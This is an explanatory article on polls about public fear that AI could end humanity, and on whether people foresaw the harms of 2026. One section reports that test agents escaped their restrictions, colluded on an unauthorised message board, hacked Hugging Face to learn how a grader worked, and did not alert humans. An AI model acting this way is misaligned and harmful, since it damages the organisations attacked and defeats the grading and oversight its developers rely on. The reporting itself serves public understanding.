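# Public fear of AI as a threat to humanity, and whether people expected its harms

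## Background: the kinds of AI danger and the events of 2026

Many people tell pollsters they fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity. Researchers have used opinion polls, forecasting exercises and experiments, most of them in the United States, to study what people are afraid of, how likely they think it is, and where the belief comes from. The subject drew new attention between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that, during tests, AI systems had broken into the computers of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

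Many commentators responded that people had long predicted harm of this kind. Hugging Face, the victim in the best-known case, wrote that the attack fitted a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", Cyber Daily reported. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, had the opposite reaction, which she described in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Surveys from before the incidents give a mixed record of what the general public had predicted. One difficulty is that worrying about a harm is different from predicting it, and both are different from remembering afterwards that one predicted it. Such memories are unreliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable after it has happened than before.

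### Kinds of danger

Existential risk is the risk that some event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. A ruined future includes one in which people survive but can never regain control of their own affairs. Researchers quoted in WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) gave the standard example of AI systems that are more powerful than people and do not care whether humanity survives.

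An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a many-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. When asked to fix a program, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read the files, change them and test the result with nobody watching.

Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance, and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

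Autonomous harm is harm an AI system does through actions that nobody instructed. The press often writes that such a system has "gone rogue". *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) includes a small, clear case from July 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip went into spam and never reached a detective.

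Existential risk is defined by the scale of the harm, while misuse and autonomous harm are defined by its cause, so either could in principle grow into an existential catastrophe. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may mean any of these or something else. For example, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as separate risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A person who feared AI-written fraud in 2024 did not necessarily foresee an agent that hacks a company unprompted.

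It is also sometimes unclear whether a harm counts as autonomous. Industry critics told the Associated Press that many of the 2026 incidents came from security lapses by the companies. In several of them, engineers had instructed a model to break into a make-believe target, not a real company, and had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet.

### How an opinion poll works

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a sample, often one or two thousand people. For a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An American pollster might draw home addresses at random from a postal list and write to the people who live there. Some pollsters recruit a standing panel this way and then question its members online.

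An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who typically signed up through a website or an advertisement in return for small payments. The pollster picks respondents who match the population on age, sex, education and so on, then weights the answers, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily. This is cheaper and faster, but weighting corrects only for differences the pollster can see. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and schooling, a poll about AI will be slanted the same way. Probability samples can be slanted too, since most people who get an invitation ignore it. Careless answers also distort polls, especially estimates of rare beliefs. If 4 respondents in 100 tick yes or no at random, they add about 2 percentage points to the estimate for a belief that almost nobody holds, but barely change the estimate for one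 that half the public holds.

The margin of error measures the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give some answer, the conventional 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a poll of 1,000 respondents who split evenly, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat. A subgroup of 250 people has a margin of 6.2 points, twice that of the full sample. The difference between two separate polls of 1,000 has a margin of about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50 to 53 percent after some incident could easily be noise. The formula assumes random selection. Pollsters who use opt-in panels often print a similar number, but it holds only if their weighting has removed the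 panel's bias. The margin of error also doesn't account for the effect of question wording.

In surveys about AI, a concern question asks how worried someone is about an outcome, such as "How concerned are you that AI could end the human race?" A likelihood question asks how probable the outcome is, or whether and when it will happen, such as "How likely is it that AI will end the human race within 50 years?" People can worry about things they think are unlikely, as when a homeowner worries about fire but puts the chance of one this year well below 1 percent. Someone may also be sure that AI will write most advertising and not mind. So when most people say they are concerned about a harm, that doesn't show that most people expect it. Many published figures come from questions of neither type, such as the finding, cited by campaigners in 2023, that 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatened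 humanity's future.

For a forecast to be checked later, it must describe an outcome and set a deadline, and ideally give a probability. It must also be made before the event. A survey that asks people in August whether they had expected what happened in July measures what they remember expecting.

### Warnings before 2026

Public warnings by experts are a second record of what people expected, and the same test applies to them. On 11 January 2015, researchers from universities and industry signed an open letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). More than 11,000 people have signed it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The letter was less alarming than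 later retellings can make it sound. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) does not mention extinction. It refers to "potential pitfalls", calls the possible benefits huge, and asks for research into making AI systems "do what we want them to do".

The language had changed by 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI developers: Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. No leader of Meta signed. Critics objected at the time that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, and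 that companies stood to gain if the public thought their products were that powerful.

Neither document contains a date, a probability or a description of how the harm would happen. That made it easier for thousands of people to sign. It also means nobody can score them as forecasts, and an incident like the one in July 2026 neither fulfils nor refutes them.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a specified flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and meant them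 to work separately and without internet access. An unreleased research model accounted for most of what followed.

The test's designers had mistakenly included some impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198. Agents stuck on them found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, and from 8 July they were pooling their work on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

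METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest count. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

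METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated grader worked. Many of them could already produce the right flag by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check that record, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

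Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway, though some declined. WYSO reported that at most six considered alerting a human and none did, which surprised even people who had warned about AI for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, had expected the agents to be more selfish and more willing to inform on one another. Whether experts predicted the incident therefore depends on how it is described, because an AI agent hacking a company was a familiar scenario, but hundreds of agents colluding to benefit a group surprised at least some specialists.

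The public learned of these events in stages. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent on 16 July, before it knew whose agent it was. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI indicated at first that the agents had been trying to cheat on a test. The message board's scale and the agents' interest in the grader became widely known only on 26 August, when OpenAI and METR published their reports. People surveyed in early August were therefore reacting to less information than people surveyed in September.

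OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It conceded that an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. It also said that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. These are the best-documented advance signs of the attack, but the public could not see them because they were internal to OpenAI.

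METR's staff acknowledged several limits to their findings. OpenAI chose the period under review and could redact the text, though METR stated that the report mentions all important redactions except where it notes otherwise. The review did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because there was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI tools to read it.

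### Disclosures by other companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to check their records. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic had audited 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had reached real organisations, in cases going back to April. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Meta followed in August, and Google in September after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*.

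| Company | First disclosed | When it happened | Organisations breached | How the models got online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July 2026 | July 2026 | Hugging Face; a customer of the cloud company Modal | Agents got around the restrictions |
| Anthropic | 30 July 2026 | April 2026 onwards | Three, unnamed | Error in the test set-up |
| Meta | 5 August 2026 | Not disclosed | One, unnamed | Error in the test set-up |
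| Google | 18 September 2026 | May 2026 | Three, unnamed | Error in the test set-up |

The last column separates OpenAI's case from the rest. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) drew this distinction early, but headlines about "rogue" AI tend to blur it. OpenAI's list of organisations that its agents might have affected also kept growing. It had notified more than 100 of them by the end of September, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, though much of that activity was far milder than the July attack.

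The incidents became public in nearly the reverse of the order in which they happened. Google's model broke into three companies in May, and the public heard about it four months later. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic had found its cases "because they started looking for them" and that nobody knew how common such hacking was. A burst of news in one summer can therefore reflect increased searching as much as a change in the AI systems, and people who judged the trend from headlines could not tell which.

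### The calls to slow down

The next warnings came from inside the companies. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in widely shared posts that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Unlike the statements of 2015 and 2023, his estimate included both a probability and a time frame. Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, published his reasons on 11 September.

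In an essay published the following day, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed within hours and put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027. The heads of DeepMind, Microsoft's AI division and xAI also backed a slower pace, according to Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026).

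All of these statements came after the July attack, so none counts as a prediction of it. They also make it harder to measure the attack's own effect on public opinion, because people polled in late September had heard about the hacking, the resignations and the executives' alarm within a few weeks of one another. They had also heard the rebuttals. President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax", Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that each company should set its own pace, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who had signed the open letter of 2015, rejected the idea of a pause.

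## How many people fear that AI could end humanity, and how the wording changes the answer

At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A survey by the polling company YouGov, which finished on 1 March, had found only 41 percent concerned that a technology would end the human race. The hacking incidents and the calls for a slowdown came between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Recent surveys support figures from about one American in six to about three in four, depending on what a pollster asks and which answers a journalist counts.

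### Four polls side by side

The 73 percent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, 11 percent were not concerned at all, and about 2 percent did not answer.

Two weeks earlier, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a "significant" risk and 26 percent a moderate one. These add up to 63 percent, which several outlets reported as two thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

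YouGov drew its 2,177 respondents from an opt-in panel. Fourteen percent were very concerned and 26 percent somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race (41 percent combined, because of rounding). Another 45 percent were not very or not at all concerned.

The claim that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity comes from an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, which asked 1,770 adults how likely they found several predictions about AI (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). The margin of error was 3.1 points. *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), a column by Jerry Hildenbrand in Android Central, reports that 53 percent rated the statement "AI will destroy humanity" somewhat or very likely. The column's subtitle says most Americans think this will happen "one day", but the statement people rated didn't mention a time.

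| Poll | Interviews | US respondents | What people judged | Answers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35% | 73% |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% | 63% |
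| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will end the human race | Very 14%, somewhat 26% | 41% |

Sampling error explains little of this, since the totals lie ten or more points apart and the published margins of error are two or three points. How much each difference in wording contributes is harder to say. Pollsters can test the effect of a phrase by showing it to a random half of the sample. Yahoo/YouGov did that in October 2025 with a question about demolishing the East Wing of the White House. Half the respondents also read a quotation from President Trump praising the project, and approval was 26 percent in both halves. The four polls in the table differ in several ways at once, so comparing them gives weaker evidence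 about wording. Some other surveys help by asking the same people two versions of a question.

### Worry, possibility and time

People can worry about things they think unlikely, so a question about concern should produce higher figures than a question about the likelihood of the same outcome, especially when that outcome is as bad as extinction. This can't fully explain the differences in the table, because the two concern questions produced the highest and lowest totals.

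The questions also describe different outcomes. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to worry that future systems "could potentially threaten" survival, and someone can have that worry and still believe that humanity will cope with the threat. YouGov described a technology that *will* cause the *end* of the human race, which is a much stronger claim.

In an older poll, more people accepted a weak claim about AI's dangers than a strong one. In July 2023 YouGov questioned 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 86 percent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, while three in four Democrats and Republicans alike believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from two months earlier, the source of the 61 percent that campaigners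 cited in 2023, doesn't fit this pattern. The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that this was the share who said AI could threaten civilization, which fewer people accepted even though it is arguably the lesser harm.

YouGov's early 2026 question was also unusual in asking about technology without naming AI. Its total was the lowest of the four, although the broader wording should logically have raised it, because anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should also worry that a technology will. Perhaps many respondents did not think of AI without a prompt, or thought of phones and television, since the rest of the survey dealt with technology in general and 62 percent called its effects on their own lives positive. If so, some of the fear that other pollsters record is prompted by the mention of AI in their questions.

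Answers to the survival questions also don't show whether people fear AI itself or the people using it. Quinnipiac asked separately which worried people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about people using the models to harm others. So some of Quinnipiac's 73 percent may have been picturing a terrorist or a hostile government using AI, and a headline about fear of "rogue AI" would misdescribe their concern.

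The time limit may matter most, and none of the four questions has one. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18 percent of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within the next decade, and 51 percent thought so for the next millennium. Without a time limit, a respondent who expects machines to replace humanity by 2030 and one who expects it in 2900 can both truthfully agree that AI will destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used limits of 10 and 50 years when it replicated and extended a YouGov poll in April 2023, but most of the widely quoted figures come from questions with no limit.

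### Middle answers, agreement and the undecided

Every total in the table includes a milder answer. Excluding people who were only "somewhat" concerned lowers Quinnipiac's total from 73 to 38 percent and YouGov's from 41 to 14 percent. Both ways of counting are valid. "Somewhat concerned" is still concern, but it is also an easy answer for someone who has no firm view and doesn't want to seem complacent about a threat to humanity.

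The totals also depend on how many people don't take a side. Only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer. In YouGov's survey about 14 percent were neither concerned nor unconcerned, and in Politico's about 15 percent fall outside the published answers, presumably because they didn't know. Among people who took a side, YouGov's 41 percent becomes 48, and Politico's 63 percent becomes 74, which matches Quinnipiac's figure on the same basis. The ten-point gap between the two September polls may therefore reflect how easily respondents could say "don't know" more than any difference in how much Americans fear AI.

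Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, especially on subjects they have seldom thought about. The Yahoo survey shows signs of this. Android Central lists five predictions that respondents rated, and a majority found each one likely. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The two shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of the sample must have given both answers, though the two predictions are hard to reconcile.

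A mid-2026 poll for The Economist had a similar result. YouGov (2026) showed people five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, and majorities agreed with most of them. This is weaker evidence, because a person can consistently hold both kinds of view. For example, 83 percent agreed that AI cannot know what love or friendship mean, and 61 percent agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they keep their capacity for relationships.

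The Yahoo results could reflect thoughtless agreement or the way people read "somewhat likely". Many people may take the phrase to mean "quite possible", so they can apply it to futures that exclude each other, as a voter can think that either of two candidates might well win. On that reading, the 53 percent did not say that AI would probably destroy humanity.

Another YouGov survey suggests that few of them could have meant that. In mid-August 2025, ten weeks before the Yahoo interviews, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34, a pandemic with 26 and an asteroid with 22. Robots or artificial intelligence got 16 percent. Humanity can go extinct only once, so anyone who puts the chance of AI causing it above one half must also think AI is the most likely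 cause. If people answered consistently, at most about 16 percent put the chance that high.

There are three possible objections to this argument. "Destroying humanity" may mean something short of extinction, a person who fears that AI will start a nuclear war might have ticked nuclear war instead of AI, and opinion may have moved a little in ten weeks. All three effects would have to be large to close a gap of 37 points. On the same list, 3 percent of the sample chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives a rough idea of how many people answer carelessly or as a joke.

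### A week of alarming headlines

Public First began its interviews on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared and five days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) noted that warnings by current and former Anthropic employees were in the news at the time. Quinnipiac introduced its own results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. People asked about a danger in such a week have fresh examples in mind, and some will repeat what they have just heard.

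These events can't account for all of the fear, because Yahoo's 53 percent and the three in four of July 2023 both came before them. Measuring how far the news of 2026 shifted opinion requires repeated questions with the same wording.

Two German polls from that week show how much wording can matter. According to Sonntagsblatt's *Umfrage* (2026), YouGov asked 2,161 eligible voters between 11 and 14 September about a temporary halt to the development of especially powerful AI. The question supposed that experts had serious doubts about whether the risks could be controlled, and 64 percent were in favour. Public First, interviewing from 13 to 15 September, asked German adults to choose between pausing because AI is already good enough and carrying on for the sake of large benefits. Only 45 percent chose the pause, 19 points fewer than in the YouGov poll. Both questions were about policy, but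 mentioning experts' doubts or possible benefits can shift answers to other questions about AI too.

### Recomputing the 63 percent

Politico's headline figure depends heavily on the 26 percent who chose "moderate risk". With them, the calculation is

$$17 + 20 + 26 = 63$$

and without them it is

$$17 + 20 = 37$$

The share falls from a clear majority to a clear minority, a drop of about twelve times the poll's 2.2-point margin of error. This decision therefore affects the result far more than the sample size does.

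There is a reasonable case for counting the moderate answers, since most people would refuse even a small risk of death for a modest benefit. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Didier Coeurnelle, who coordinates the campaign group PauseAI in Belgium, argued that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding in mid-air. By that standard, a moderate risk to all of humanity is very serious. The case against is that people often choose the middle of a scale when they have no strong opinion, and that "moderate" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

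The 63 percent figure supports saying that most Americans think AI poses a real risk to humanity's existence. They outnumber those who see little or no risk by almost three to one. The figure doesn't show that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. It also doesn't show that a majority is "terrified", as Landymore's headline says, because respondents were rating a risk, not describing how they felt.

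The 37 percent figure shows only that more than a third of Americans consider the risk significant or worse. They don't necessarily expect the catastrophe to happen. Someone who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent could reasonably choose "significant" and still think humanity is much more likely to survive than not.

Only the 17 percent who answered "almost certain" seem to be making a prediction, and news outlets have reported even that answer inconsistently. The Blaze reported that they believe AI *will* almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore reported that they are almost certain AI *could* wipe everyone out. The second claim is weaker, because a person can be sure that something could happen while thinking it very unlikely.

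The gap between parties changes much less when the moderate answers are left out. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. The shares who answered "significant" or "almost certain" were 43 and 34 percent. Nearly all of the gap comes from the "significant" answer, which 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose. In both groups, 17 percent called destruction almost certain.

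Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* avoided most of these problems by printing the breakdown next to the total. It also warned readers not to treat majority opinion as a guide to the real odds.

### The same question in six countries

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany over the same three days. IRTAFAX (2026), a Ukrainian-language outlet, reports that between 55 and 65 percent, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none. Digi24 reports figures near two thirds for the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Canada, which implies that Spain and Germany were somewhat lower.

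The share of Americans who see some danger is therefore not unusual, and at least one other country's was slightly higher. But 17 percent of Americans thought humanity's destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 percent across all six countries, or about 11 percent across the other five if the average weights every country equally. The share who chose "moderate" was nearly the same, at 26 percent in the United States and 25.8 percent on average.

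A separate German survey used a different method and got a similar result. The research arm of Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, telephoned 1,006 people aged 16 and over in the second week of October, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Umfrage* (2026). Etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 49 percent feared that an AI acting independently could wipe out humanity. When Public First asked its question in Germany, somewhat over half had seen at least a moderate risk. The Bitkom result is useful because people who answer the telephone have not volunteered for an online panel, and because an industry association has no obvious reason to exaggerate the fear.

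Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) also reports that 56 percent of Germans see AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. Since 49 percent fear extinction, at least 5 percent must hold both views, and probably many more do. They may think extinction is a remote possibility that the benefits outweigh, or they may not have compared the two answers. As in the United States, more people worry about misuse than about AI acting on its own, with 80 percent seeing AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity.

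### Whether the answers mean much

Critics object that people give such opinions easily, since choosing "significant risk" takes no effort and commits them to nothing. Many have never considered the question before and will not think about it again, so a small change in wording can change their answer. The polls provide considerable support for this objection. Americans endorsed incompatible predictions in October 2025. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that seven months later 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, about half of Yahoo's figure.

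Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, made a related objection to the six-country poll. He said it showed a classic technology panic, with few bad effects today and a lot of fear about the future. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. Digi24 quotes him as saying that most people had not felt AI's benefits but had heard many frightening stories, and that experience would catch up with the fear.

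Two surveys give little sign that people who know the technology well are calmer about it, as they should be if unfamiliarity caused the fear. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63 percent of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and people who never used the tools were less concerned. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, 43 percent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all adults. However, frequent users in 2023 were early adopters and may have differed from the rest of the public in other ways, so Chilson's forecast about the effect of experience could still come true.

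The usual reply to the objection that it is easy to tell a pollster you fear AI is that polls repeatedly find similar answers. In 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and in 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned about much the same thing. Trump and Harris voters give broadly similar answers, as do adults in six countries, and a telephone poll in Germany found roughly the same result as an online one.

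This reply is good but weaker than it looks. The six national results come from one firm using one questionnaire in one week, so any flaw in the question would affect all six. The answer scale may have such a flaw. If "very small risk" and "no risk" were separate options, as the press reports suggest, then three of the five answers count towards the headline figure, and random answers would produce a figure of 60 percent. Random answers would also look alike across parties and countries, so agreement between groups can't rule them out.

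Differences between groups are better evidence that people are answering the question. In Bitkom's survey, 61 percent of those aged 65 and over feared that AI could wipe out humanity, compared with 34 percent of those under 30. Random answers would not vary with age in this way. People who gave 18 percent when asked about a decade and 51 percent when asked about a millennium evidently paid attention to the deadline too.

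But which groups are most fearful depends on the question. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to choose the most likely causes of extinction, 21 percent of young people picked AI, compared with 11 percent of those aged 65 and over. Republicans picked it slightly more often than Democrats, although the Democratic side was more fearful in both 2026 polls with a party breakdown. Part of the reason is that respondents could pick only three causes, and 56 percent of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. The count therefore leaves out Democrats who fear AI a good deal but fear three other things more.

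## What the public expected before the harms arrived

Before July 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI would do some kind of harm. Far fewer people predicted a specific harm by a specific date. A Swedish survey shows this most clearly. Opinion was divided on the poll questions that came closest to asking about AI systems that act without instructions.

The interview date matters more here than the publication date, which can be months or years later. A paper published in 2025 contains guesses that Americans made in 2023, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a survey in June 2026 that they had conducted in October 2025.

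### Harm of some kind

In the Wisconsin survey, Eom, Mackey and colleagues questioned 2,519 American adults online (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Of these, 69.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, while 11 percent disagreed. A smaller majority, 51.7 percent, expected valuable unintended outcomes, so at least 21 percent expected both. Twenty percent strongly agreed that there would be harmful outcomes, compared with 6 percent for valuable ones.

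People who agreed with the statement were predicting that AI *will* have harmful outcomes, not just worrying that it might. But the prediction could hardly turn out wrong, because the statement doesn't specify the harm, its severity or a deadline. Only 34.9 percent thought AI would make life worse for the average person, so at least a third of the sample expected harmful surprises without agreeing that people would be worse off overall.

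Majorities had expressed similar views earlier in the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a series of American polls by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in spring 2023, 75 percent of respondents agreed that robots and AI may be harmful to future generations. Seventy percent thought robots and AI may harm people in the United States, and 59 percent thought robots and AI may harm them personally. All three shares had risen since late 2021. "May be harmful" is a weaker claim than the Wisconsin one, and it also doesn't specify when the harm would occur.

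The most specific harm that a clear majority of Americans expected was fewer jobs. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 70 percent thought advances in AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. But those respondents could have expected anything from a slight decline to mass unemployment.

### Particular harms and dates in Sweden

Sociologists at Umeå University asked Swedes to choose dates for more drastic outcomes. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to fill in an online questionnaire, then mailed a paper version to people who had not answered after several reminders. Between June and October 2024 they received 1,026 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 25 percent. People interested in AI may have been more willing than others to reply.

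For each question, respondents first chose between two statements, for example that AI will or will not lead to a very large increase in unemployment. Those who chose "will" then picked one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. Respondents could not choose "somewhat likely", so their answers are easier to interpret than those in most American polls. The table shows the sums of the published shares for the shorter periods.

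| Outcome | Will happen at some point | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 9.0% | 27.8% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 6.5% | 20.2% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 12.9% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
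| Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% | 4.8% | 13.1% |

No single harm was expected by a majority. A third of Swedes expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control, but fewer than one in ten expected them within a decade. Slightly more, 10.8 percent, expected them in more than 20 years. People expected damage to jobs and democracy sooner, most often in six to ten years. Almost all of the predicted dates are still in the future, so it is too early to say who was right.

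Oddly, more people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match humans at every job. Some respondents may have thought of jobs such as nursing, which they could not imagine any machine doing, however intelligent. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that the wording of the jobs question encouraged scepticism, because AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about whole occupations than when asked about tasks.

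The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of groups whose members tend to give the same pattern of answers. They applied it to five of the six questions, leaving out the one about jobs, and settled on three groups:

- Optimists, 47 percent of the sample, nearly all expected medical breakthroughs, and 60 percent of them expected better living standards. Only 21 percent expected mass unemployment, 14 percent damage to democracy and 11 percent uncontrollable superintelligence.
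- Ambivalent respondents, 42 percent, mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but 70 percent of them expected mass unemployment, 69 percent damage to democracy and 65 percent uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Sceptics, 11 percent, expected little of anything. A third of them foresaw medical breakthroughs, and none foresaw better living standards.

The number of groups was partly a judgement call. One standard criterion favoured three groups and another favoured four, and the researchers chose the simpler three-group version.

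In the ambivalent group, three very different harms got almost the same level of agreement. This suggests that many people had a general sense that AI would turn out badly and applied it to whichever harm the questionnaire mentioned. The harms may also be connected, since someone who expects machines to escape human control has good reason to expect trouble for jobs and democracy as well. The survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

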